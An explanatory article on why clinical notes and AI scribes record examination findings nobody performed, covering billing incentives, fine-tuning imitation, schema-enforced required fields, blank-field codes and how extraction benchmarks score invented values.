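Many electronic record systems can insert a whole normal examination at once. In the Veterans Affairs system behind those 49 notes, a clinician can pick a template that inserts generic examination text into the note. According to the National Law Review (2025), the inspector general of the US health department warned in 2014 that some systems fill in template fields automatically and others produce extensive documentation from a single click. The clinician then has to delete whatever does not apply, often at the end of a busy visit, and any invented finding they overlook stays in the note.

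William Sheahan, a retired family physician in Florida, describes his experience as a patient in Medical Economics' *If it wasn't done, don't chart it* (2026). He saw a doctor about an ulcer on his left fourth toe, wearing long jeans and taking off one shoe and one sock. The note described the ulcer correctly, then reported normal reflexes in both legs, pulses behind both knees, normal sensation in both feet and no swollen lymph nodes. Nobody had checked any of these. A month later he again wore long jeans and took off the same shoe and sock, and the new note contained the same passage.

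Copying an earlier note has a similar effect. Even if the first examination was real, the copied text describes it as part of a later visit. Only 24% of hospitals had policies on copying and pasting in their record software, according to a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Parman (2014) notes in *Copy & Paste* that in December 2012 CMS had already discouraged templates built on check boxes or predefined answers, though it did not prohibit templates.

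Software can't be the whole explanation. Sandella's *Patterns of Misrepresentation of Clinical Findings on Patient Notes* covers a US licensing examination in which medical students saw 12 actors and wrote a SOAP note after each one. The examiners warned them beforehand that they could fail for misrepresenting findings. Between 2007 and 2010, 24 of 12,510 candidates failed for this reason. Their notes contained 662 invented items, including 284 from the physical examination.

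The rate is tiny, but the examiners failed only candidates with a consistent pattern, and they checked for it in a few notes from suspicious cases. The neurological examination accounted for 117 of the 284 items. Sandella suspects that students did part of it and then wrote up the usual group of findings, such as reflexes and cranial nerves, as though they had done it all. Some clinicians therefore write standard findings from memory, much as a template would insert them.

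### What the billing rules paid for

For a quarter of a century, US billing rules also rewarded a longer examination section. Under the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services* (1995), the level of a visit, and so the payment, depended mainly on the history, the examination and the complexity of the doctor's decisions. The guidelines define four types of examination, and Ohio BWC's *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* shows how many body systems each one needed:

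| Type of examination | 1995 rule |
| --- | --- |
| Problem focused | One affected area or system |
| Expanded problem focused | 2 to 7 systems |
| Detailed | 2 to 7 systems, in more detail |
| Comprehensive | 8 or more systems |

A 1997 version counted individual items, or "bullets", within the systems. Under either version, each additional normal finding could help move a visit into a better-paid category if the history and the decisions also supported it. The guidelines left the extent of the examination to clinical judgement, but a reviewer checking a claim had only the note as evidence.

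The observation studies are consistent with this incentive but don't prove that it caused the errors. The median emergency department note described eight examined systems, the threshold for a comprehensive examination, but Berdahl and colleagues did not collect billing codes. Weiner and colleagues estimated what each visit could be billed for. The note justified a higher level than the recording in 21 cases and a lower one in four. Forty notes supported a level 4 visit, the second-highest level for an office visit, but only 23 recordings did. Careless errors would raise and lower the level about equally, but a template that only adds text would raise it whether or not the doctor was thinking about money.

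In 2021 CMS stopped using the number of body systems examined to set the billing level for office and outpatient visits. Doctors now choose the level based on the total time they spend or the complexity of their medical decisions. In January 2023 CMS extended the change to hospital, emergency department, nursing home and home visits, which make up about 20% of the charges allowed under Medicare's fee schedule, according to JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2023 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*. The American Society of Hematology's summary of the rule explains that doctors must still do a medically appropriate history or examination, but its extent no longer affects the billing level.

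The changes removed the payment for listing more body systems but left the templates in place. Doctors may also keep the longer text to protect themselves in a lawsuit, which Berdahl and Schriger list among the likely causes. Sheahan's account of his toe is one patient's anecdote, but he presents it in July 2026 as his most recent experience and points out that the extent of the examination is no longer a critical factor in billing. Hospital archives still hold decades of notes written under the old billing incentives, and models trained on those archives learn from them.

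### Errors in the reference notes

Researchers who build or test scribes often use public collections that pair recorded consultations with clinicians' notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also carried out the census of three scribes, audited 98 of these reference notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took 53 from PriMock57, a set of UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, and 45 from ACI-Bench, a set of simulated US outpatient visits. They had a language model compare each note with its transcript and told it not to penalise valid paraphrase.

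All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy with their transcripts, meaning one that could change a reader's understanding of the patient or the patient's treatment. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies, and ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1.

| Material discrepancy | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench | Omission or invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 | Omission |
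| Error | 139 | 57 | Invention: a wrong version of something discussed |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 | Invention: something the transcript doesn't establish |
| Hardened uncertainty | 57 | 36 | Invention: a certainty the clinician did not express |
| Total | 566 | 320 | |

Omissions make up 56% of the total, and inventions make up the other 44%. In one example, a clinician says "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note gives a definite diagnosis.

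The auditor found about one material unsupported statement per note, or 3.5 per note (347 in total) when minor ones are included. Unperformed findings would mostly fall among these statements, but the audit doesn't count examination findings separately, so the number of invented normal examinations is unknown. The count that includes minor statements matters more for training, because ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce trivial unsupported phrases just as it does dangerous ones.

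These numbers depend heavily on the auditor, a single model applying a strict standard, and the choice of standard also made a large difference in the census. Fox and colleagues therefore put more weight on the number and severity of the discrepancies than on the finding that every note had at least one. They also point out that PriMock57's notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. The clinician who wrote a note may also have known something that isn't in the transcript. In Palm and colleagues' study, however, physicians wrote notes from recordings alone, and reviewers still reported invented content.

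ACI-Bench includes an official training set of 67 encounters. The audited notes come from outside that set, so the audit does not measure the training notes, but the same project produced both.

### How imitation produces the finding

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the notes in its training set. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how this affects what the model writes about a silent examination.

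Suppose that in 100 training visits the transcript does not mention the lungs. In 70 of them the clinician's note says "lungs clear", and in the other 30 the field is blank. If nothing else in the transcripts separates the two groups, the model has to give "lungs clear" the same probability, *q*, in all 100 cases, and the blank 1 − *q*.

Training minimises a quantity called the loss. For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text the clinician actually wrote. Averaged over the 100 visits, it is

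L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. The model that best imitates these notes therefore gives "lungs clear" a probability of 0.7, even though it has no evidence for the finding. A model that gave it a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of 1.64, so training would push the probability back towards 0.7.

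The software must then turn probabilities into text. With *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable option, so the scribe writes "lungs clear" in the note for every such visit, although clinicians wrote it for only 70% of them. If the software instead picks at random according to the probabilities, the phrase appears in about 70% of the notes. Many systems use a setting called *temperature* to favour likelier options without always choosing them. At a temperature of 0.5, the phrase would appear in about 84% of the notes.

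Greedy decoding can also benefit the patient. If only 45 of the 100 notes had said "lungs clear", the scribe would always leave the field blank. A modest change in the training notes can therefore reverse the scribe's behaviour.

This calculation gives the same result whether or not the clinicians told the truth. Suppose that all 70 who wrote "lungs clear" had listened to the chest without commenting aloud, and that the 30 who left a blank had not listened. The training notes would then record no unperformed examinations, but their text would be the same, and so would the model trained on them. If it drafted notes for 100 new visits like these, it would write "lungs clear" in all of them, including the 30 in which nobody listened. The other 70 entries would still be invented, even if most turned out to be right.

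Even with dishonest notes removed from the training data, the remaining notes would therefore still have to match what the transcript supports. Methods that clean the training notes aim to ensure this.

A real scribe is more complicated than this example because it writes one token at a time and clinicians phrase the same finding in different ways. If the 70 notes were split evenly among three wordings, each would have a probability of about 0.23, and the blank, at 0.3, could become the most likely single option. The probability of writing a finding also depends on the rest of the transcript, so it varies from visit to visit. The pattern in the emergency department notes suggests that a model trained on them would give too high a probability to throat findings in patients with chest pain, because many of these patients' notes reported a throat examination that no observer saw.

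### Whether scribes really learned it this way

Researchers have shown directly that clinicians' notes contain findings from examinations that were not done, and that some commercial scribes write such findings too. The claim that the scribes learned this from the notes is an inference, because none of the audits examined the products' training data or traced an invented finding back to training examples. The 70% in the calculation is not a measured figure either, because the observation studies did not count how often notes report clear lungs when the conversation never mentions the lungs.

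The inference is still reasonable, because this kind of training teaches models to imitate their examples. It also explains why the invented findings tend to be plausible and normal rather than random. General-purpose models could have learned the pattern from medical notes and textbook examples in their original training text, without any fine-tuning on visits.

But other causes would produce similar notes. A template with a heading for every organ system encourages a model to write something under each one, whatever it learned from clinicians. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 hallucinated far less under some instructions than others, without any retraining. A prompt that told the model to write "not mentioned" was enough to override what may have been a learned habit. In the census, Scribe A recorded no physical examinations over the telephone while the two other products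 did, and different instructions could explain this as easily as different training.

Researchers could separate these causes by training one copy of a model on clinicians' original notes and another on the same notes with the unsupported findings removed. They would then give both copies the same template, instructions and transcripts, using transcripts that don't mention an examination. If imitation is the main cause, the second copy should leave many more examination fields blank.

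## How required fields force an answer

*Template-completion pressure* is the tendency to supply a value because the form has a place for it. Some output formats add to this pressure by not allowing empty fields. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models questions they could not answer from their input, and changed only the format of the reply. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2% of prose replies, in none when the form offered a way to decline, and in 100% when the form had required fields.

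### How software blocks the right answer

Programs that read a model's output usually need it in a fixed structure. Developers often use JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A *schema* lists the fields and what each may contain, such as free text, a number, or one value from a fixed list. A *required field* can't be left empty. An *escape value* is a permitted entry, such as "insufficient evidence" or null (JSON's marker for "no value"), that lets the model decline to answer.

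A developer can describe the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the required format. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text is valid. After every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and lowers the probability of all the others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, training alone got a model to match the schema 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

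Suppose the clinician in the sore-throat visit says the chest exam can wait until next time. The transcript now supports the entry "not examined", and the model gives that entry a probability of 0.90. But the lungs field in the schema accepts only "normal" or "abnormal".

| Value | Model's probability | After blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not examined | 0.90 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Abnormal | 0.02 | 0.20 |

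The software removes the blocked value and *renormalises* the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1. For "normal" this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80. Greedy decoding then writes "normal" every time, while random sampling writes it in 80% of such notes and "abnormal" in the other 20%.

The result would be the same if the model were more certain that the examination was not done. If it gave "not examined" a probability of 0.99, "normal" 0.008 and "abnormal" 0.002, the probability of "normal" would still be 0.80 after "not examined" was excluded and the other two were rescaled to sum to 1. The finished field doesn't show that the model put nearly all its probability on something else. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* explains that the grammar applies only to the final output, not to the reasoning before it. A model could therefore reason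 correctly that nobody examined the chest and still have to choose between "normal" and "abnormal".

The example simplifies two things. Real values often take several tokens, and the software blocks tokens one at a time, so the exact figures can differ. The model also usually receives the schema before it starts writing, which can shift its probabilities towards the permitted values before the software blocks anything.

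A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can't emulate optional properties with Structured Outputs*, shows the effect of blocking alone. A developer told GPT-4o to pick out the location and temperature unit from a request and to return null if the user had not named a unit. The request was "Give me the temperature in Portland". With the schema enforced, the model returned "C" for Celsius. When the developer turned enforcement off and changed nothing else, the model returned null.

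The schema allowed the unit to be text or null, but its list of permitted values contained only "F" and "C". One developer had adapted it from OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, and another fixed the schema by adding null to the list. The November 2026 version of the guide still omits null from the list in its example. A developer who copies that example for a lungs field may wrongly believe that the model can leave the field blank.

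### One question in three formats

For PhantomFill, Usman wrote inputs that lacked the evidence needed to answer, so any concrete answer would be invented. Forty social media posts came with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and the models had to describe how people were reacting. Twenty customer-support tickets came with details such as priority and call length, but with "call audio not transcribed" in place of the message. The models had to give the customer's mood, main complaints and a representative quote.

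Each model answered in three formats:

- *Prose*, in two to four sentences.
- *JSON with an escape value*, where every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or null.
- *JSON with required fields*, which needed a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a quote, and had no escape value.

Usman proposes two metrics. The *coerced fabrication rate* is the share of outputs in the required-field format that give concrete values for unanswerable fields. The *escape utilization rate* is the share of outputs that do not give such values when an escape value is available. A short program computes both by checking the fields, so neither depends on an LLM judge. The prose answers did need an LLM judge, which agreed with a second judge from another model family 93% of the time.

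Nine of the thirteen models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and range in size from 0.8 to 26 billion parameters. The other four are commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the social media posts, the table gives the share of outputs with invented answers. Each figure comes from 40 trials per model, except for the two JSON figures for Opus, which come from 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
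| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused all 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
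| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when answering in prose and in all 40 with required fields. In one case it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence intervals, 0% to 13% and 91% to 100%, are far apart. Usman ran the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools and only described the schema in the prompt, so asking for a completed form was enough to produce the effect without constrained decoding.

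The paper's broader claim, that "the form itself causes hallucination", fits the other models less well. Eight of the nine open models already invented answers in at least 82% of their prose replies, which left little room for a form to raise the rate. Haiku's rate fell from 55% to zero when fields were required, because it refused to fill in the form.

### When the escape value goes unused

Eight of the nine open models invented answers in 92% to 100% of trials even when every field accepted an escape value. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by reporting that all nine ignored the escape value, since the larger Gemma model used it in 40% of trials. Sonnet, a far more capable model than any of the nine, used it in only 10%.

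Usman then ran five of the open models with constrained decoding. Without an escape value in the fixed lists, they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. That was almost inevitable, because the software blocked every honest entry for sentiment. When the lists included the escape value, the five models still invented answers in every trial. In about 200 trials, they used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the quote.

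Usman takes this pattern as a sign that the models decline to use the escape value when it would mean giving up an answer. The counts can't establish a motive, though, and a simpler explanation is that the models assigned a higher probability to a guess than to the escape value. The model trained on clinicians' notes in the earlier example wrote "lungs clear" for the same reason, although it could have left a blank. Adding an escape value makes a blank possible, but the model may also need training to use it.

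### Fixed lists, free text and refusals

The results for the support tickets depend on the type of field. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or with an escape value, and invented something in all 20 trials with required fields. The invention was mostly in one place:

| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's mood | Fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
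| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

For the mood, the model reported a "frustrated" customer based on a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. For the quote, it wrote "no quote available". The abstract says the model quoted customers it never heard, which these counts contradict. Free text leaves room for a disclaimer that a fixed list does not allow. In a medical template, a free-text lungs field can hold "not documented in the recording", but a choice between "normal" and "abnormal" has no place for it.

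The three Claude models differed on the social media posts. Haiku refused the required fields every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill them honestly, Sonnet filled them with invented crowd opinions in 90% of trials, and Opus mostly refused. On the customer tickets, none of the three invented anything in any format. A model's rate of invention on one kind of field is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, and neither rate shows what the model would write about a patient's lungs.

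Usman concludes that resistance comes from training rather than size. That is plausible, but the three models differ in version as well as size, and Usman had no access to their training.

A refusal is honest, but it breaks any program that expects a completed form. If a scribe refused to fill in the sore-throat template because of the lungs field, the clinician would get an error message instead of a draft, and the red tonsils and temperature would be lost too. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in a format it had made up, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The receiving program would still reject this, but a developer could write code to recognise it. On the posts, only GPT-5.5, when given an escape value, invented nothing and returned no broken forms.

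When Usman supplied the call transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so the refusals were not blanket caution.

### Instructions and gaps in free text

Usman tried telling six models not to guess, with an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and asked for an explicit statement when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, on an earlier version of the task, the instruction reduced invented answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Opus did well with or without it. Phi-4 went from inventing every answer to inventing none, by returning null in every field. The schema didn't allow null, so constrained decoding would have blocked at least the null for sentiment.

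This is the weakest part of the study because each model had only ten trials. Even if a model invents an answer in all ten, its true rate could be as low as about 72%.

A pilot study from November, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), had much better results with a single sentence of instruction. Its questions had three parts, and the reference material supplied with them often covered only some of the parts. For example, the material might say that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge but not whether healthcare is then free. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each gave 150 answers in free text. Without further instructions, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama did so for 90%.

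Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. The instruction also made Llama withhold 7% of the answers that the material did contain, which would be needless blanks in a medical note.

The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one author, and Haiku was both a tested model and the judge. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates were 2% and 9%, so the main result holds. Sonnet's results were less favourable for the parts that the material did cover, where it flagged an unsupported claim in 17% of Haiku's answers and 19% of Llama's, even when the models had the instruction. Many of the remaining failures overstated the material, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a firm requirement of 6.5. Clinicians' reference notes contain the same fault.

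Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. An instruction nearly stopped the model from filling gaps in the pilot but had no effect in PhantomFill when the fields were required. The tasks differ, but the two results are compatible. The pilot's instruction told the model what to write when information was missing, and the model could write that in free text. No option on PhantomFill's fixed list would have followed the instruction, so the model had to break either the instruction or the format.

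Models can also fill gaps when they write free text. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write discharge summaries from the notes of 100 real visits. The notes had gaps where words had been removed to protect privacy, and they instructed the model not to include information that was not in the note. Reviewers still found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries. The most common kind, accounting for 15 of the 48 hallucinations they categorised, was a guess at the removed text.

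In one case, the patient's diagnosis was migraine, but the gap hid it, and GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, likely due to a stroke. A physician scored this error 6 out of 7 for potential harm, the highest score in the study.

No schema forced these guesses. A missing word in a sentence may lead a model to fill the gap, much as an empty field in a form does, because in ordinary text a word would follow. The prompt also told the model not to add anything, but not what to write in a gap. The pilot's sentence gave the model something to write, as did the "not mentioned" instruction that accompanied few hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' work. That may explain part of the difference, but Williams and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and no study has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same notes.

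### How far the results apply to medical notes

PhantomFill didn't include medical records. Usman expects them to give the same results but says the study has not shown this. The study is the work of one independent researcher and used invented inputs in English, with at most 53 trials per figure. The command-line tools may also have added instructions that Usman could not see. Audits of commercial scribes examine finished notes, and a reader can't tell from those whether the product used a strict schema.

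PhantomFill did not test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's guide now recommends for new projects, or Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic's guide now covers. Its results for the Claude family are a reason not to assume that a newer model does better.

Other recent benchmarks measure different things. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured how accurately models extract values and found that enforcing a schema changed accuracy by between −0.007 and +0.033 on a scale of 0 to 1. PhantomFill's results are compatible with this, because a format can leave accuracy almost unchanged where the source has an answer and still force the model to invent one where it doesn't. Valid structure also doesn't show that the content is correct. On the audio tasks in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, most models produced valid JSON at least 80% of the time, but the best one scored only 0.237 for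 value accuracy. *EviBench* (November 2026) does count answers given where the model should have abstained, but combines them with wrong values and false citations in a single rate.

### Designing a field that can stay blank

Usman advises putting an escape value in every required fixed list and measuring whether the chosen model uses it. Model providers' rules affect how a developer can do this.

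OpenAI's strict mode accepts a schema only if every field is required. A developer can make a field effectively optional by allowing null, as the company's 2024 announcement does for the due date and owner of a task in meeting notes. OpenAI's guide warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in that case. PhantomFill did not test this combination of an escape value and an instruction to use it.

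Anthropic limits each request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as "text or null". A full examination template could exceed both limits. When a schema is too complex, the guide suggests making fields required and, if a field always has a "reasonable default", having Claude fill it in. This is harmless for a temperature unit, but the obvious default for a lungs field is "normal", so following the advice there would have Claude record normal lungs even when nobody had examined them.

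A safer way to stay within the limits is to add "not documented" to the fixed list as an ordinary text value. The field is then required and has only one type, so it counts towards neither limit.

Developers could also make the field optional. dottxt's *Optional Fields*, documentation from a company that makes structured-output software, warns that making every field required forces a model to hallucinate missing values, and recommends requiring only the fields that a program can't work without. That makes sense for many databases, but a missing field in a medical note is ambiguous for the same reason as a blank in charting by exception. A required field with an explicit escape value leaves a visible entry.

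#### Giving a reason for the blank

A form can also record why a value is missing. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a list of codes for this. HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, defines them in its *CodeSystem*. HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason*, in a version generated in November 2026, still contains 15 codes, several of which fit gaps that scribes have filled with guesses.

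| Situation | Code |
| --- | --- |
| The clinician says the chest can wait until next time | not-performed |
| Nobody asks about allergies | not-asked |
| The clinician asks about allergies and the patient doesn't know | asked-unknown |
| The patient declines to answer | asked-declined |
| The patient answers, but the recording is inaudible | unknown |
| A privacy process has removed the diagnosis | masked |

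A scribe in the census recorded an aspirin allergy when the answer was inaudible, and GPT-4 replaced a removed diagnosis with vertigo and a stroke. With these codes available, a model would have had a correct entry to choose in both cases.

None of the codes fits an examination that the clinician may have done without speaking. HL7 defines "unknown" as a value that is expected to exist, so it is wrong for the lungs in the sore-throat visit. "Not-performed" is wrong for the neck. A scribe's drafts therefore need a separate value, such as "not documented in the recording".

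The sore-throat template could have two fields for each part of the examination. The first, *status*, takes one of three values: "finding stated", "stated as not examined" or "not documented in the recording". The second, *finding*, takes free text and stays empty unless the status is "finding stated". A short program can reject any draft with a finding under either of the other two statuses.

The order of the fields also matters, because what the model has already written influences what it writes next. If the status field comes first, the model writes "not documented in the recording" before it reaches the finding. OpenAI's software keeps the order in the schema, but Anthropic's moves optional fields to the end, so both fields should be required to keep the status first.

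| Part examined | Status in the draft | Finding in the draft | After the clinician's review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throat | Finding stated | Tonsils red | Tonsils red |
| Temperature | Finding stated | 38.1 °C | 38.1 °C |
| Neck | Not documented in the recording | Empty | No swollen glands |
| Heart | Not documented in the recording | Empty | not-performed |
| Lungs | Not documented in the recording | Empty | not-performed |

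The design still depends on the model choosing the right status. A model like the smaller ones in PhantomFill might write "finding stated" for the lungs and then "clear on both sides". The program would accept this because the two fields agree.

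## How form-filling benchmarks score a blank

Even when a format allows a blank, a model may fill the field anyway, so developers need tests that count how often this happens. Forms are easier to test than free-text notes because a grader who knows the right entry can check each named field directly. Yet three prominent form-filling benchmarks publish no separate result for fields that should be empty. Another benchmark, *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), does, and it found that even the best model put a value in 7% of the fields that should have been empty.

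### Five outcomes for one field

If the grader knows what the source gives for a field, the model's entry has one of five outcomes.

| Source gives | Model enters | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value | The same value | Correct value |
| A value | A different value | Wrong value |
| A value | A blank | Omission (a needless blank) |
| No value | A blank | Correct blank |
| No value | Any value | Invention |

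Form-filling benchmarks usually score a wrong value separately from a value entered in a field that should be blank, because misreading a number is a different fault from filling an empty field. In a free-text note, both would count as inventions because the source supports neither.

Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, define these outcomes formally. They collect public data on how batteries age, and use language models to find facts such as a battery's chemistry in web pages and papers. A careless model might guess the chemistry from the name of the dataset. For each field, their model must return either a value *v*, with a word-for-word quotation that supports it, or the symbol ⊥, which means that it abstains. The correct entry *v*\* is also ⊥ if no source states the fact. They distinguish four outcomes:

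- *Correct extraction*: *v* = *v*\*, and neither is ⊥.
- *Incorrect extraction*: the source gives a value, but the model returns a different one.
- *Correct abstention*: *v* = *v*\* = ⊥.
- *Hallucination*: *v* is a value, but *v*\* = ⊥.

The list does not name omissions, where *v* = ⊥ although the source gives a value. Omissions show up only in *coverage*, the probability that the model returns a value, P(*v* ≠ ⊥). The other measure, *conditional error*, is the probability that a returned value is wrong, P(*v* ≠ *v*\* | *v* ≠ ⊥). Zhu and colleagues aim to maximize coverage while keeping the conditional error below a set limit.

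In the sore-throat visit, the faithful note fills two of five fields, both correctly, so its coverage is 40% and its conditional error is zero. The fully filled note has 100% coverage, but three of its five values are invented, so its conditional error is 60%. If conditional error is limited to 5%, the faithful note scores better than the fully filled one. A note containing only the temperature would also meet the limit, but its coverage would be only 20%.

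This objective can still reward inventions if the error limit allows them. Suppose a form has 100 fields and the source gives values for 95. One model fills those 95 correctly and leaves five blank, while another fills the same 95 correctly and invents the last five. The second model's conditional error is 5%, but its coverage is 100% instead of 95%, so it scores better if the limit permits 5% error. Measuring coverage only over fields for which the source gives a value would remove this incentive. Zhu and colleagues provide definitions but publish no extraction scores, so their paper gives no evidence of how often models invent values.

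### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Two unrelated companies released benchmarks called ExtractBench in 2026, one in February and one in July. Both give a model a document and a schema, then compare the model's JSON output with known answers.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026), from Contextual AI, uses 35 PDF documents, including company filings, loan agreements and CVs. Its scoring software distinguishes a field with a value, a field with an explicit null, and a field that is missing from the output. It records an omission when the right answer is a value but the field is missing, and a hallucination when the right answer is null but the model gives a value. Ferguson and colleagues separate the two because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination can pass false information on to other software.

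Their results don't use this distinction and report only how often the models produced valid JSON and how many fields were correct. Across 210 attempts by six models, 51% of the outputs were valid. Only 4.6% of fields passed, because every field in an invalid output counted as a failure. Within valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed. None of these figures shows how often a model filled a field that should have been null. The prompt also asked for "all the required information" without telling the models what to do when a document lacked it.

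Most of the failures were related to length. No model produced valid JSON for a financial schema with 369 fields. Enforcing the schemas with constrained decoding lowered the overall share of valid outputs to 37%, largely because every provider rejected the CV schema as unsupported. The length problem has since eased. In the July benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, returned output for tax-return schemas with more than 1,300 fields.

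#### The July version

In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (July 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 documents. They told the general-purpose models and coding agents to use null for anything the document did not contain. They treat a missing field as null, give a correct null the same credit as a correct value, and count a value in a field that should be null as an error. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of returned entries that are right) with recall (the share of expected entries the system got right). For fields that hold a single value, both equal the share of fields that are right.

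LlamaIndex employees built the benchmark, and the company's product LlamaExtract Agentic Plus ranks first with 95.6%, ahead of Codex with 93.6%. They released the data and scoring code, so outsiders can check the result. In the answer key for ordinary documents, an entry becomes a candidate answer when several extraction systems agree on it. If all of them invented the same value, the key could contain it, and a system that correctly left the field blank would lose credit. This is less of a concern for the 169 scanned forms, where a person checked every field.

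Zhang and colleagues describe filling blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, but they don't report how often it happens. Their scores on dense documents range from 54.4% to 95.5% and don't separate invented entries from misread values, missed checkboxes and documents for which a system returned nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no usable output for 43 of the benchmark's 370 documents.

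They do show one example, a payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. Each claim has a status, such as "APPROVES" or "DENIES", but the status field for the individual service line is blank. A system from the company Datalab copied the claim's status into the blank field. GPT-5.4 Nano filled it with text from a heading. LlamaExtract and Anthropic's Claude Code left it blank. The example shows that an invented entry can come from a real value elsewhere in the document, but a single page chosen by a vendor can't establish how often each system does this.

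For some checkboxes, the July rule accepts either false or null when the box is empty. That is reasonable on a tax form, where an unticked box usually means no. In an examination template, "murmur: false" means somebody listened to the heart and heard no murmur. A scribe test with the same exception would give full credit for "murmur: false" even when nobody had listened to the heart.

### The sore-throat notes, scored

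The transcript gives values only for the throat and temperature, so the entries for the neck, heart and lungs should be blank. The table shows the three draft notes scored in four ways. The first column uses the July rule.

| Note | All five fields | Only fields with known values | Blank fields filled | Known values left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
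| Empty | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Fully filled | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

If a benchmark scores only the fields with known values, the fully filled note ties with the faithful one because its three invented entries aren't counted. Scoring all five fields puts the faithful note first.

The grader has to convert "not documented in the recording" to null before applying the July rule. The rule compares entries exactly, so without this step it would count the faithful note's three explicit blanks as inventions.

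A single score over all fields still depends heavily on how many should be blank. If *k* fields have known values and *b* should be blank, a note that fills every field and gets all the known values right scores *k*/(*k* + *b*), and an empty note scores *b*/(*k* + *b*). The empty note scores higher than the filled one in this example only because three of the five fields should be blank. With eight known values and two blanks, the filled note would score 80% and the empty one 20%.

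In the July benchmark's scanned forms, annotators marked where the value appears on the page for about 84% of the checked fields, and most of the other fields are blank. A system that read every value correctly but invented something for every blank could therefore score around 84% on those forms.

The last two columns of the table avoid this problem by giving the share of truly blank fields that the model fills and the share of known values that it leaves out. Adding easy fields to the form doesn't hide invented values, and a model can't improve both rates by always guessing or always leaving blanks.

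### Valid JSON and correct values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* found a gap between valid JSON and correct values in text as well as audio. On questions about written text, 99.9% of GPT-5.4's outputs matched the schema, but its value accuracy was 0.825 on a scale of 0 to 1. The best of the 21 models, GLM-4.7, reached 0.830. On text taken from scanned pages, the highest value accuracy was 0.672.

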